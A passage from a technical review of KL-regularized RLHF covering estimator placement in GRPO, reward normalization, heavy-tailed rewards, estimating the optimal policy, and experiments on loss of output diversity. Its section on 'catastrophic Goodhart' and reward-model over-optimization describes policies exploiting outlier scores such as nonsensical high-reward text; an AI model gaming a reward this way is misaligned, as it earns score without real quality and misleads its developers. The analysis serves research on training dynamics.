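Typicality bias makes it harder to tell whether sharp rewards or overshooting training reduced diversity, because it favors the same answers as frequency feedback. Repeating the training with other random seeds may not distinguish typicality bias from frequency feedback, but the reward model's scores can, because only the former raises the common answer's score.

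### The penalty the software applies

The β in a configuration file may not describe the penalty that acts on the policy. Developers can't sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the KL divergence from sampled ones. If q is the ratio ref/π of a token's probabilities given the text before it, the *K1* estimator sums −log q over the tokens of the response, and the *K3* estimator sums q − 1 − log q. Both are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

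An estimate of the KL penalty can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the estimate for each response and the chance of sampling that response, and the full gradient includes both effects. Training includes only the change in sampling if the estimate is subtracted from the reward, and only the change in the estimate if it is added to the loss, which training minimizes directly.

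For K1, the change in the estimate averages to zero. Shah and colleagues show that K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss gives no penalty at all on average. They tested the combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Estimator and placement | Average effect on the policy | Mathematics runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended KL penalty | Stable |
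| K1 in the loss | None, as if β were 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A biased penalty | Accuracy collapsed partly or completely |
| K3 in the loss | A forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |

Putting K3 in the reward can push a policy away from the reference policy. Suppose the policy gives a one-token answer a tenth as often as the reference policy does, so q is 10. K1 is then −2.3, and subtracting β times K1 from the reward gives the answer a bonus. K3 is 6.7, so subtracting β times K3 penalizes the answer and makes it rarer still. Shah and colleagues measured a collapse in accuracy, not diversity, in these runs, but the formula implies that K3 also pushes against rare answers.

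K3 in the loss matters most because GRPO popularized it. For a one-token answer, it makes the penalty the forward KL divergence, so the optimum no longer depends exponentially on the reward gap. In the example from GX-Chen and colleagues with a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, K3 in the loss lowers the odds at the optimum from about 10⁴³:1 to about 200:1. The optimum is still narrow, but the less favored answer would appear about once in every 200 responses instead of practically never.

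Shah and colleagues' entropy measurements fit this difference. On both the mathematics and biology tests, entropy stayed lower with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. But the model with lower entropy was also more accurate, and higher accuracy can lower entropy by itself.

Even a correctly implemented penalty can change during training. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Other developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. A comparison with the optimum must then use the β and reference policy in place when training ended, and that optimum can be far from the one defined by the original settings.

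### Dividing rewards by their standard deviation

GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each response's reward, then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, the division scales both equally. In the common version of GRPO, the penalty is in the loss instead, so the division changes only the rewards. If the standard deviation is 0.1, every reward gap becomes ten times as large relative to the penalty's coefficient, β.

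This treats a near-tie like a strong preference. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, and the policy gives the better one with probability p. In a large group, the better answer's normalized advantage is √((1 − p)/p) and the other's is −√(p/(1 − p)), no matter how large the reward gap is. With K3 in the loss, the push from the reward balances the pull of the penalty when

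√(p(1 − p)) = β(p − 1/2)

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective gives the better answer 99.75% of the time when the reward gap is 0.6, but only 55% of the time when the gap is 0.02.

The difference counts as excess concentration, but training converged to the target that its update rule implies, so it did not overshoot in the ordinary sense. The normalization changed the objective, and a researcher who ignored it would wrongly attribute the excess concentration to the optimizer.

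This effect is weaker in real groups because different wordings of the same answer receive different scores, which keeps the standard deviation from shrinking to the size of the gap. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, normalization turns a gap of 0.02 into only about 0.04. When two correct answers receive the same verifiable reward, their advantages are equal before and after the division, so normalization can't explain why a model drops one of them.

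In the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO kept about as many distinct kinds of answer as RLOO, which does not normally divide by the standard deviation. There was no sign that this division narrowed the answers further, although a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Rewards with extreme outliers

The formula for the optimum also assumes that Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is finite. Z is infinite if the distribution of scores is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence close to zero.

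The proof uses a policy that moves a small probability, c/t, onto responses that score above t. These responses add about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made them. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so as t increases the divergence shrinks to zero while the gain in reward stays near c. No policy is optimal, because another one always scores higher. If the extreme scores are reward-model errors, the responses need not get any better. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the rule that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

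A language model with a limited response length can give only finitely many responses, so an optimal policy always exists, but one outlier can dominate it. Suppose the reference policy gives some nonsensical text once in a million responses, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points above everything else. Giving that text 1% of the time raises the average reward by 10 points and adds 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. The optimal policy gives it almost every time, even at β = 10.

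Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of such outliers in existing reward models. Besides sampling texts, they searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and its log-probability under the reference model was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be more than 60 times the gain in reward.

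Even with a lighter tail, the optimum can be badly behaved at some values of β. If the chance of a score above x falls as exp(−x/s), Z is finite only when β is greater than s. The Starling scores fell off faster than an exponential, which avoids this problem over the range that Kwa and colleagues sampled, and capping the scores avoids it entirely.

Outliers also widen the gap between the optimal policy and the one training can find. A policy that learns from groups of 16 responses would produce a one-in-a-million text about once every 62,500 groups. The optimal policy could therefore produce that text almost every time, while the trained policy stays diverse because it has never produced it.

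## Measuring how far trained language models lie from the optimum

A researcher with the trained policy, the reference policy and the reward model can check whether the trained policy is at the optimum without computing it. The simplest check needs only the scores and probabilities of a few dozen responses to the same prompt. Measuring the distance from the optimum in nats is harder because it requires log Z.

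### The consistency check

At the optimum, every response satisfies

log(trained probability / reference probability) = r/β − log Z

A plot of this log ratio against the reward is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1/β, and log Z only shifts the line up or down. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the same condition for a pair of responses: their reward gap equals β times the difference between their log ratios. If the policy is not at the optimum, dividing the reward gap by that difference gives the pair's *effective β*, the coefficient that would have made the policy's changes optimal.

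A slope steeper than 1/β means the effective β is smaller than the actual one, so training has favored high-scoring responses too strongly. A shallower slope means training stopped before reaching the optimum. Scatter around the line means training has changed the probabilities of responses for reasons other than reward.

Suppose that training on the earlier example with three answers, at β = 0.1, produces a policy with probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01:

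| | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum | Trained policy | Log ratio at the optimum | Log ratio after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.020 | −1.03 | −3.22 |
| Second answer | 1.2 | 0.300 | 0.794 | 0.970 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| Third answer | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.010 | −2.03 | −3.00 |

The first two answers have a reward gap of 0.2 and log ratios that differ by 4.39, so their effective β is about 0.046. The last two have a gap of 0.3 and a difference of 4.17, which gives about 0.072. Both are below 0.1, so the policy is too sharp for β = 0.1. It isn't optimal for any other positive β either, because the first answer scores higher than the third but has lost a larger share of its probability.

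The KL divergence from the trained policy to its optimum equals log Z − J/β, which is 11.03 − 10.89 = 0.14 nats. Despite this seemingly small gap, the policy's entropy is only 0.15 nats, compared with 0.59 for the optimum. The collision probability is 0.38 for the reference policy, 0.66 for the optimum and 0.94 for the trained policy, so the objective accounts for about half of the added concentration, and the rest is in excess of the optimum.

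The check takes little compute for a language model. Running both models over a response gives each token's probability under each model, and summing the differences in log probability gives the log ratio. The responses should come from both policies, because the reference policy rarely produces the high-scoring responses that training favors, and the trained policy rarely produces the ones that training has suppressed. Only responses to the same prompt can be compared, because log Z differs between prompts.

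The pattern of the scatter can give some evidence of its cause. If frequency feedback moved the policy, then among responses with equal scores, those more common under the reference policy should have higher log ratios. If the cause was random drift, the scatter should change with the random seed.

The line is straight only for the ordinary KL penalty. For one-token answers trained with K3 in the loss, rearranging the formula for the forward-KL optimum gives ref(y)/π(y) = (Λ − r(y))/β, so plotting this ratio against r(y), without the logarithm, should give a straight line with slope −1/β.

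### Released models compared with human preferences

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ran a coarser version of this check on released models. They measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher probability to the response people preferred. They then calculated the accuracy a model would have at the optimum from the reference policy's probabilities and the share of raters who preferred each response. They report a range because they didn't fix a single β.

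Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, ranked 40% of pairs correctly. At the optimum it would have ranked between 91% and 100% correctly, depending on the value of β, with a median of 99%. The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B also ranked 40% correctly, compared with a median of 93% at its optimum. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the scores only to 53% and 54%.

These models seem to have moved too little on these pairs, which is the opposite of overshooting. But the result is weak evidence about diversity, because the pairs come from a fixed dataset, and a model could leave their order almost unchanged while producing too narrow a range of responses. The optimum here is also based on the raters' choices rather than the scores of each model's own reward model, so any error in the reward model counts as distance from the optimum. Small groups of raters can also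 inflate the target, because a preference looks certain when a few people all agree.

Chen and colleagues blame the shortfall on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that DPO has great difficulty reversing even mildly wrong rankings in the reference policy. That may explain the 42% they found for each of two DPO models, but it can't explain the result for Llama 2 Chat.

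### Estimating log Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so the obvious way to estimate it is to sample responses from that policy and take the mean of exp(r/β), which is a form of *importance sampling*. This works when the optimum is close to the reference policy. For example, if the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 and β is 0.1, a thousand responses give Z to within about 23%, or roughly 0.2 nats in log Z.

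The method fails when β is small compared with the spread of scores. At σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the responses that contribute most to Z score about 10 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a thousand responses scores about 3.2 above it. If the mean score is zero, the true log Z is 50, but the estimate would typically be about 26. The number of responses needed grows roughly as exp(KL(opt ‖ ref)), which is e⁵⁰ here. Underestimating log Z makes the policy look closer to the optimum than it is, and can even make the estimated distance negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

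Drawing the responses from the trained policy can help. Each response then needs the weight

w(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)

to correct for the change of sampler. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that if the sampler matches the target exactly, every weight equals Z. Equal weights are the same condition as a straight line with slope 1/β in the consistency check.

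This estimate is least reliable for a collapsed policy. The trained policy in the example gives its second answer 97% of the time, so a sample of 30 responses has a 40% chance of containing only that answer. All the weights are then equal, so the estimated distance from the optimum is zero.

Samples from the optimum would show what the trained policy has dropped, and *rejection sampling* can produce them. The researcher draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each one with probability exp((r − M)/β), where M is a score that no response exceeds. The kept responses are exact samples from the optimum. In the three-answer example, with M = 1.2, this method keeps 38% of responses. With normal scores, σ = 0.2, β = 0.1 and a maximum of 4 standard deviations above the mean, it keeps about one in 400. With σ = 1 and the same β, it would keep about one in e⁵⁰ even if the maximum were 10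 standard deviations above the mean.

A researcher who has samples from both distributions does not need to know log Z. The average of log w is log Z − KL(π ‖ opt) over the trained policy's responses and log Z + KL(opt ‖ π) over the optimum's. Subtracting the first average from the second cancels log Z and leaves the sum of the two KL divergences. In the example the averages are 10.89 and 11.29, so the sum is 0.40 nats, of which KL(π ‖ opt) is 0.14 and KL(opt ‖ π) is 0.26. The researcher can also compare diversity directly by counting the kinds of answer in each set of samples.

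With verifiable rewards, the optimum approaches the reference policy's distribution over correct answers as β goes to zero. Dymetman points out that if this limit is the target, KL(π ‖ target) is infinite for any policy that gives wrong answers some probability, as every ordinary language model does. The researcher therefore has to use the optimum for the actual β as the target, or measure KL(target ‖ π) instead.

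### Bounds from sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao and colleagues make sampling more efficient by judging responses before they are complete. Their method, *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, generates many responses in parallel, one token at a time. A learned *twist function* predicts the average of exp(r/β) over the possible endings of each unfinished response. The algorithm copies promising responses, drops unpromising ones and tracks weights that correct for this selection.

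The weights give an estimate of Z that is right on average even if the twist function is poor. Because the logarithm is concave, the average logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on log Z. To get an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues place one exact sample from the target among the responses and keep it through every round of selection. Both bounds approach log Z as the number of parallel responses grows. If they are close together, the researcher knows log Z accurately, but a large gap is a warning that the estimate is unreliable.

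They tested the bounds on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The target was the rare stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Importance sampling from the untrained model generally found no such story. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same model's samples eventually produced tight bounds, and choosing each token with the twist function required far fewer parallel responses.

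The upper bound requires an exact sample from the optimum, which is hard to obtain when the optimum is far from the reference policy. Collecting 2,000 exact samples took several hours for stories of only 20 tokens, with β = 1 and the logarithm of the classifier's toxicity probability as the reward. At the equivalent of β = 0.1, Zhao and colleagues could no longer produce exact samples, so they had no upper bound.

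### Distances measured in small models

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to measure how far policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, were from their targets. The tasks were writing toxic stories, writing one-star product reviews, and *infilling*, in which the model had to write 15 tokens that would lead naturally into a given continuation.

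| Task | Model | Tokens generated | KL(policy ‖ target), nats | KL(target ‖ policy), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | TinyStories-33M | 20 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| One-star reviews | GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Infilling | TinyStories-33M | 15 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

PPO therefore missed the optimum in all three tasks, by about a nat in two of them and much more in infilling. These numbers don't show whether the policies were too narrow, because Zhao and colleagues didn't report the entropy of the policies or the targets.

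The infilling result does separate the optimization gap from the policy-class limit. Distributional policy gradient (DPG), an algorithm that minimizes KL(target ‖ policy), trained the same kind of network to a KL(policy ‖ target) of 13.27 nats. PPO ended 6.1 nats higher, even though its objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(policy ‖ target). Since the network could represent a better policy than the one PPO reached, at least 6.1 nats of PPO's distance from the target is an optimization gap. The comparison is uneven because DPG trained on exact samples from the target, while PPO trained only on its own responses.

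In the other direction, KL(target ‖ policy), DPG reached 4.90 nats and PPO 14.07. A large value means the policy gives very little probability to some responses the target often produces, which is consistent with the policy having dropped good answers. But PPO's high KL(policy ‖ target) means it also often wrote passages that didn't fit the continuation, so it may simply have learned the task badly.

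Another direct comparison with the optimum found the opposite error. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) plots the ratio of trained to reference probability for models that continue film reviews, alongside the same ratio for the optimum. On these prompts, DPO gave too much probability to responses in the reference policy's long tail and matched the optimum's peaks poorly. The paper's own method, EXO, followed the optimum more closely. DPO trains on fixed comparisons, so its errors may differ from those of reinforcement learning.

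No known study has measured how far a large language model trained with RLHF is from its optimum. The published distances come from small models, very short responses and classifier rewards, so we can't use them to infer the distance for a modern chat model.

### Reward against KL

Plotting average reward against KL divergence from the reference policy does not require log Z. The optima for all values of β form a curve on this plot called the *frontier*. Each optimum has the lowest KL divergence possible for its average reward, because a policy with the same reward and a lower divergence would have a higher J than the optimum, which is impossible. A policy with more divergence than the frontier has at the same average reward is therefore not the optimum for any β.

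For normally distributed scores, eliminating β from the earlier formulas for the optimum's reward and divergence gives

rise in average reward = σ√(2 KL)

so quadrupling the KL divergence doubles the gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds a similar square-root pattern for performance on a "gold" reward model with 70 billion parameters, which stands in for human judgment. The smaller reward models that guided optimization had learned from M of its comparisons. Performance grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of log M, whichever was smaller. With too little comparison data, performance levels off even though the optimization procedures, such as picking the best of many samples, don't involve reinforcement learning. A plateau in true quality is therefore no evidence that training has missed its optimum. To look for such a miss, the researcher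 has to plot the reward that training used.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

*Best-of-n* sampling is a useful reference point because it needs no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With normal scores, the best of 1,000 responses averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The optimum with that average has a divergence of 5.25 nats, so best-of-n is only about 0.7 nats from the frontier.

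*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls the formula a bound, and it can be far above the true divergence when only a few answers exist. In the three-answer example, the best of 1,000 samples is almost always the second answer, so the true divergence is about 1.2 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. Using the formula for tasks with short answers could therefore make best-of-n look much less efficient than it is.

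In an early comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3 models with PPO and found that reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Some of these steps can increase the divergence without increasing the reward.

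However, Gao and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in nearly all of these runs, so nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary movement. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty scored higher on the reward model used for training, so the runs without a penalty were off the frontier. The penalty did not measurably improve scores on a separate gold reward model that stood in for people, although they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

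*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later compared several algorithms, including PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, in 22 training runs on a task that rewarded positive sentiment. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence over the whole range, even when PPO trained on the true reward function. So the PPO policies can't have been optimal, and errors in a learned reward model can't explain all of the shortfall. The policy-class limit doesn't explain it either if both methods trained the same model. But the experiment dates from 2023 and used a simple task, and a better implementation of PPO might have come closer to the optimum.

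Later papers often plot frontiers using something other than the training reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots win rate against KL divergence, where the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for response length changed the relation between win rate and divergence. These curves show how far it is useful to move from the reference model, but they can't show whether a policy is at its optimum, because GPT-4's judgments weren't the training reward.

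### Movement along the frontier and away from it

A policy can be on the frontier and still be too narrow for its β. The trained policy in the three-answer example has an average reward of 1.193 and a KL divergence of 1.044 nats from the reference policy. The optimum for β = 0.051 has the same average reward and a divergence of 1.032 nats, so the trained policy is only about 0.01 nats off the frontier. However, its entropy is about a quarter of what it should be at β = 0.1.

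This follows from an exact split of the distance. Let β′ be the coefficient whose optimum has the same average reward as the trained policy. Then

KL(π ‖ opt for β) = KL(π ‖ opt for β′) + KL(opt for β′ ‖ opt for β)

The split works because the log ratio of the two optima depends only on the reward, so its average is the same for the trained policy and the optimum for β′. KL(π ‖ opt for β′) is how much more the trained policy diverges from the reference policy than the optimum for β′, which lies on the frontier. The other term is the distance along the frontier, which is zero when β′ equals β. In the example, the total of 0.140 nats consists of about 0.011 off the frontier and 0.129 along it.

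The hand-picked policy in Dymetman's toy case gives the opposite result. It lies 0.64 nats from the optimum at β = 0.2, and about 0.63 of those are off the frontier, because its correct answers all earn the same reward. When good answers earn different rewards, a policy that narrows towards the best ones gains reward and looks as if it were trained with a smaller β. This narrowing is easy to miss on a frontier plot, especially one that doesn't mark each run's β and the β at which its reward would be optimal.

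### Why entropy needs a separate measurement

A policy can have extra KL divergence without losing diversity. In the three-answer example, a policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475 has an average reward of 1.05, about the same as the optimum at β = 1. It is 0.51 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.01 for that optimum, because it has moved probability from the common first answer to the rare third one. This policy has lost some diversity, with an entropy of 0.86 nats. The earlier optimum with a separate entropy bonus also exceeds the frontier, but it is more diverse than the reference policy.

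Trained models can also move far from the reference policy while their entropy rises, so high KL divergence is not always a sign of collapse. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus divided by response length. The entropy bonus rose during training in the runs that over-optimized the reward model and fell in the stable runs. With a KL penalty instead, the 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed stable and its KL divergence stayed small. Most settings had only one run, so the link between entropy and over-optimization is tentative.

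To measure excess concentration, the researcher needs the entropy of the optimum as well. Taking the average of −log opt(y) over samples from the optimum gives

H(opt) = log Z − (average reward)/β − (average of log ref(y))

with both averages over the optimum. This formula subtracts large quantities, so a small error in log Z matters. Comparing the number of distinct kinds of answer in equally large samples from the policy and the optimum is often more practical.

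### Limits for large models

The true optimum may depend on responses that no one has seen, such as the one-in-a-million outlier described earlier. Even if that response scores only 2 points above all the others, which score the same, the optimum at β = 0.1 assigns it a probability of 99.8%. Ten thousand samples from the reference policy would miss it 99% of the time. The estimate of log Z would then be 6.2 nats too low, and the optimum would look broad when it is extremely narrow. If the response never comes up in training either, it is more useful to compare the trained model with the optimum over responses that appear in a stated number of samples.

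Small differences also add up over long responses. An average distance of 0.02 nats per token totals 10 nats over 500 tokens, and all of it could come from choices between synonyms. Grouping responses by kind removes these differences from the comparison, but the researcher still needs enough samples from the optimum to estimate how common each kind is.

Averages over prompts can mislead here, as they can with verifiable rewards. Suppose that two prompts have normally distributed scores with σ = 1, and that a policy moves 8 nats from the reference policy on one prompt and not at all on the other. It gains 4 points on the first prompt, which is on that prompt's frontier, so it averages 4 nats and 2 points. But moving 4 nats on both prompts would gain 2.8 points on average. The policy looks inefficient even though it is on the frontier for each prompt, because its effective β differs between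 them. Plotting each prompt separately would show this difference and which prompt has lost its diversity.

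## Training experiments that change one cause at a time

Changing one feature of training can show why a policy became narrow, but only if we know what the change affects. The reward, β, the reference policy and the form of the penalty determine the optimum. The starting point, the learning rate, the number of responses per update and the length of training affect only the path training takes. Several popular remedies change both the optimum and the path, so when they work, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

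### Larger and smaller KL coefficients

Raising β usually moves the optimum towards the reference policy and also strengthens the pull that limits overshoot. But with verifiable rewards, the optimum keeps the reference policy's ratios among correct answers at every β. If the balance among correct answers changes with β in this setting, at least some runs missed the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues measured this balance when they varied β on the task of picking 1 or 2. Two sweeps of β on mathematics problems don't report it, but their other results still give some information about the optimum.

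Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained a model on competition mathematics using GRPO with a β of 0.04 instead of 0.001. The larger value delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. They attribute the lower accuracy to the strong penalty, which keeps the policy too close to the base model. But the optimal policy at β = 0.04 would still be accurate, even on hard questions. If the reference policy answers a question correctly once in a thousand tries, the optimal policy's odds of answering it correctly are about 70 million to 1. With K3 in the loss, as is common for GRPO, the optimal policy is right about 96% of the time. The larger β must therefore have lowered accuracy by slowing training or changing what carried over to the test questions.

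In this experiment, Lu and colleagues use "collapse" to mean a fall in accuracy, which often came with sudden spikes in entropy, rather than a loss of diversity. A delay in this kind of collapse is therefore not evidence that a larger β preserved diversity.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, ran a wider sweep. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty until just before its accuracy on test questions began to fall. They then continued training from that checkpoint with a KL penalty, setting β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 and using the checkpoint as the reference policy. They tested each model on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, with 32 responses per problem. Accuracy eventually declined at every β except 1, where it neither declined nor improved.

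After 100 steps, Huang and colleagues measured the KL divergence in both directions. A larger β greatly reduced KL(π ‖ ref), but KL(ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. KL(ref ‖ π) is large when a policy abandons responses that the reference policy gives, so they conclude that the policy had collapsed onto a few "shortcut" solutions.

But a policy also has a large KL(ref ‖ π) if it abandons only wrong answers. The formula for the optimum gives these values for a question that the reference policy answers correctly half the time:

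| β | KL(opt ‖ ref), nats | KL(ref ‖ opt), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 499 |

Every optimum in the table keeps all the correct answers in their reference proportions. A high KL(ref ‖ π) therefore doesn't show that a model has lost good solutions.

The trend is more informative. Between β = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the optimum's KL(opt ‖ ref) hardly changes, while KL(ref ‖ opt) falls by a factor of more than 100. The trained models showed the opposite pattern. The main runs used K3 in the loss, which has a different optimum, but KL(ref ‖ opt) still falls faster there. It drops from 3.1 to 0.85 nats, while KL(opt ‖ ref) drops from 0.69 to 0.50. So most of these runs were probably not at their optima after 100 steps. They could have overshot, or they could have stopped short, because a strong penalty also slows a policy's movement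 away from its starting point.

### Flatter rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same factor is equivalent to changing β, so correcting an overconfident reward model this way has the same ambiguity as a β sweep. Giving the same reward to every response above some threshold is more selective. The optimal policy then keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among good answers but still avoids bad ones.

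In the worked example with rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, the optimum at β = 0.01 produces only the second answer. If the first two answers both earn 1.0 instead, the optimum gives them 62.5% and 37.5% of the probability, and its entropy rises from almost zero to 0.66 nats. The third answer remains very rare.

Giving all good answers the same reward could distinguish between the two explanations. If reward gaps were causing the loss of diversity among these answers, the loss should stop. If training was overshooting, the loss should continue, because frequency feedback and random drift both act on equally rewarded answers.

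### Mode-anchored rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues come close to this experiment with a method they call mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), but they also change how the optimum treats the reference policy. The method first sets a threshold τ for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, the algorithm picks as the *anchor*, z, the one with the highest probability under the reference policy. It then replaces the reward of each good response y with

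r(z) + β [log ref(z) − log ref(y)]

and leaves the other rewards alone. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels ref(y), so every good response gets a probability proportional to ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β). This value is the same for all of them, and the optimum is therefore uniform over good responses.

In the worked example, a threshold of 1.0 makes the first answer the anchor. At β = 0.01, the second answer's new reward is 1.0 + 0.01 × log(0.5/0.3), or about 1.005. The extra 0.005 makes up for that answer's lower reference probability, so the optimum splits probability almost evenly between the two answers.

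Mode anchoring changes where the policy settles but not how strongly β pulls it there. In the earlier equation for two correct answers, the policy returns to a ratio of 1 instead of the reference ratio, and the factor 2βp_Ap_B stays the same. This makes the results harder to interpret for the task of picking 1 or 2, where many anchored runs kept both answers while nearly all the standard runs collapsed. If the pull was strong enough to hold a policy near an even split, it should also have held one near a moderately uneven reference ratio. One possible explanation is that the reference policy gave 2 so rarely that the standard runs often lost it, in which case the optimum contributed to the collapse.

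### The chat experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues also included mode anchoring in their chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. The model trained on 10,000 English conversations for three passes. It generated five responses per prompt, and a reward model with 4 billion parameters scored them. The threshold was an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. A larger reward model scored the responses to the test prompts.

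| | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

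The three measures of diversity gave different results. Standard training reduced semantic diversity, the average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meanings, and mode anchoring didn't restore it. But mode anchoring raised the number of distinct kinds of answer to as much as 4.62. The variety of word sequences rose with every method, including standard training.

The increase in distinct answers is also uncertain. Each count has a standard error of about 0.25. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.66 between GRPO and the best anchored model is about 1.8 standard errors, and the reverse-KL version differs from RLOO by less than one standard error. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might be more precise. The standard errors come from resampling one set of results, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

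The anchored models earned almost as much training reward as RLOO, so there was more than one way to earn a high reward on this task. But the experiment doesn't show whether standard training reached a narrow optimum or missed a broad one, because the reported settings don't include β. The threshold also changed during training, because it depended on the current policy's rewards.

Another problem is that a uniform distribution over texts need not be uniform over kinds of answer. If one kind has 1,000 wordings above the threshold and another has 10, the first kind is 100 times as likely under the optimum. This favors long answers because they can vary in more ways.

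A drug discovery experiment shows why this distinction matters. GX-Chen and colleagues added mode anchoring to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for models that generate molecules as text. On one task, the method found more high-scoring molecules without clearly covering more kinds of molecule. The average number of different high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, while a measure of how many structurally distinct groups they covered went from 67 (standard deviation 3) to 59 (standard deviation 8) over five runs.

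### Starting points and training length

Changing the policy that training starts from does not change the optimum as long as the reference policy stays fixed. Dymetman's toy experiment kept the reference fixed, and starting from a policy trained at a moderate β made the collapse much milder. Huang and colleagues also restarted training from an intermediate policy, but they made that policy the new reference, which changed the optimum.

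Changing the length of training also changes only the path. Lu and colleagues found that runs with standard methods collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. When they mixed 13 or more prompt templates during training, runs kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. The templates asked for different formats, such as reasoning inside tags or a final check of the work. The model's responses to the same question varied with the template, but this doesn't show that repeated responses to a single prompt became more varied. The average uncertainty about the next token was steadier than in the comparison runs but not consistently higher.

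Late in training, a policy can get worse on new prompts while still moving closer to the optimum on its training prompts. This may have happened in the ARMOR experiments, where training reward kept rising while accuracy on test questions fell.

To tell whether the objective favors late narrowing, a researcher can track J, the quantity RLHF maximizes. Comparing J at two checkpoints doesn't require log Z. If J falls, the policy is moving away from the optimum, so the objective doesn't favor the loss of diversity that occurs at the same time.

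This test works best late in training, because early on a large gain in accuracy can raise J even if the policy loses more diversity than the optimum does. The test also needs more responses when β is small. Narrowing from 100 equally likely correct answers to one lowers J by β log 100, which is 0.046 at β = 0.01. If both policies are right 95% of the time, detecting this difference takes roughly 200 responses from each. At β = 0.001, it takes about 18,000.

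### KL divergence between successive policies

Çağatan and Akgün used another measurement to separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimizer. Besides the distance from the reference policy, they measured the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. They compared training that used a KL penalty with training that used an entropy bonus, keeping the optimizer the same and adding each term to the reward in the same way.

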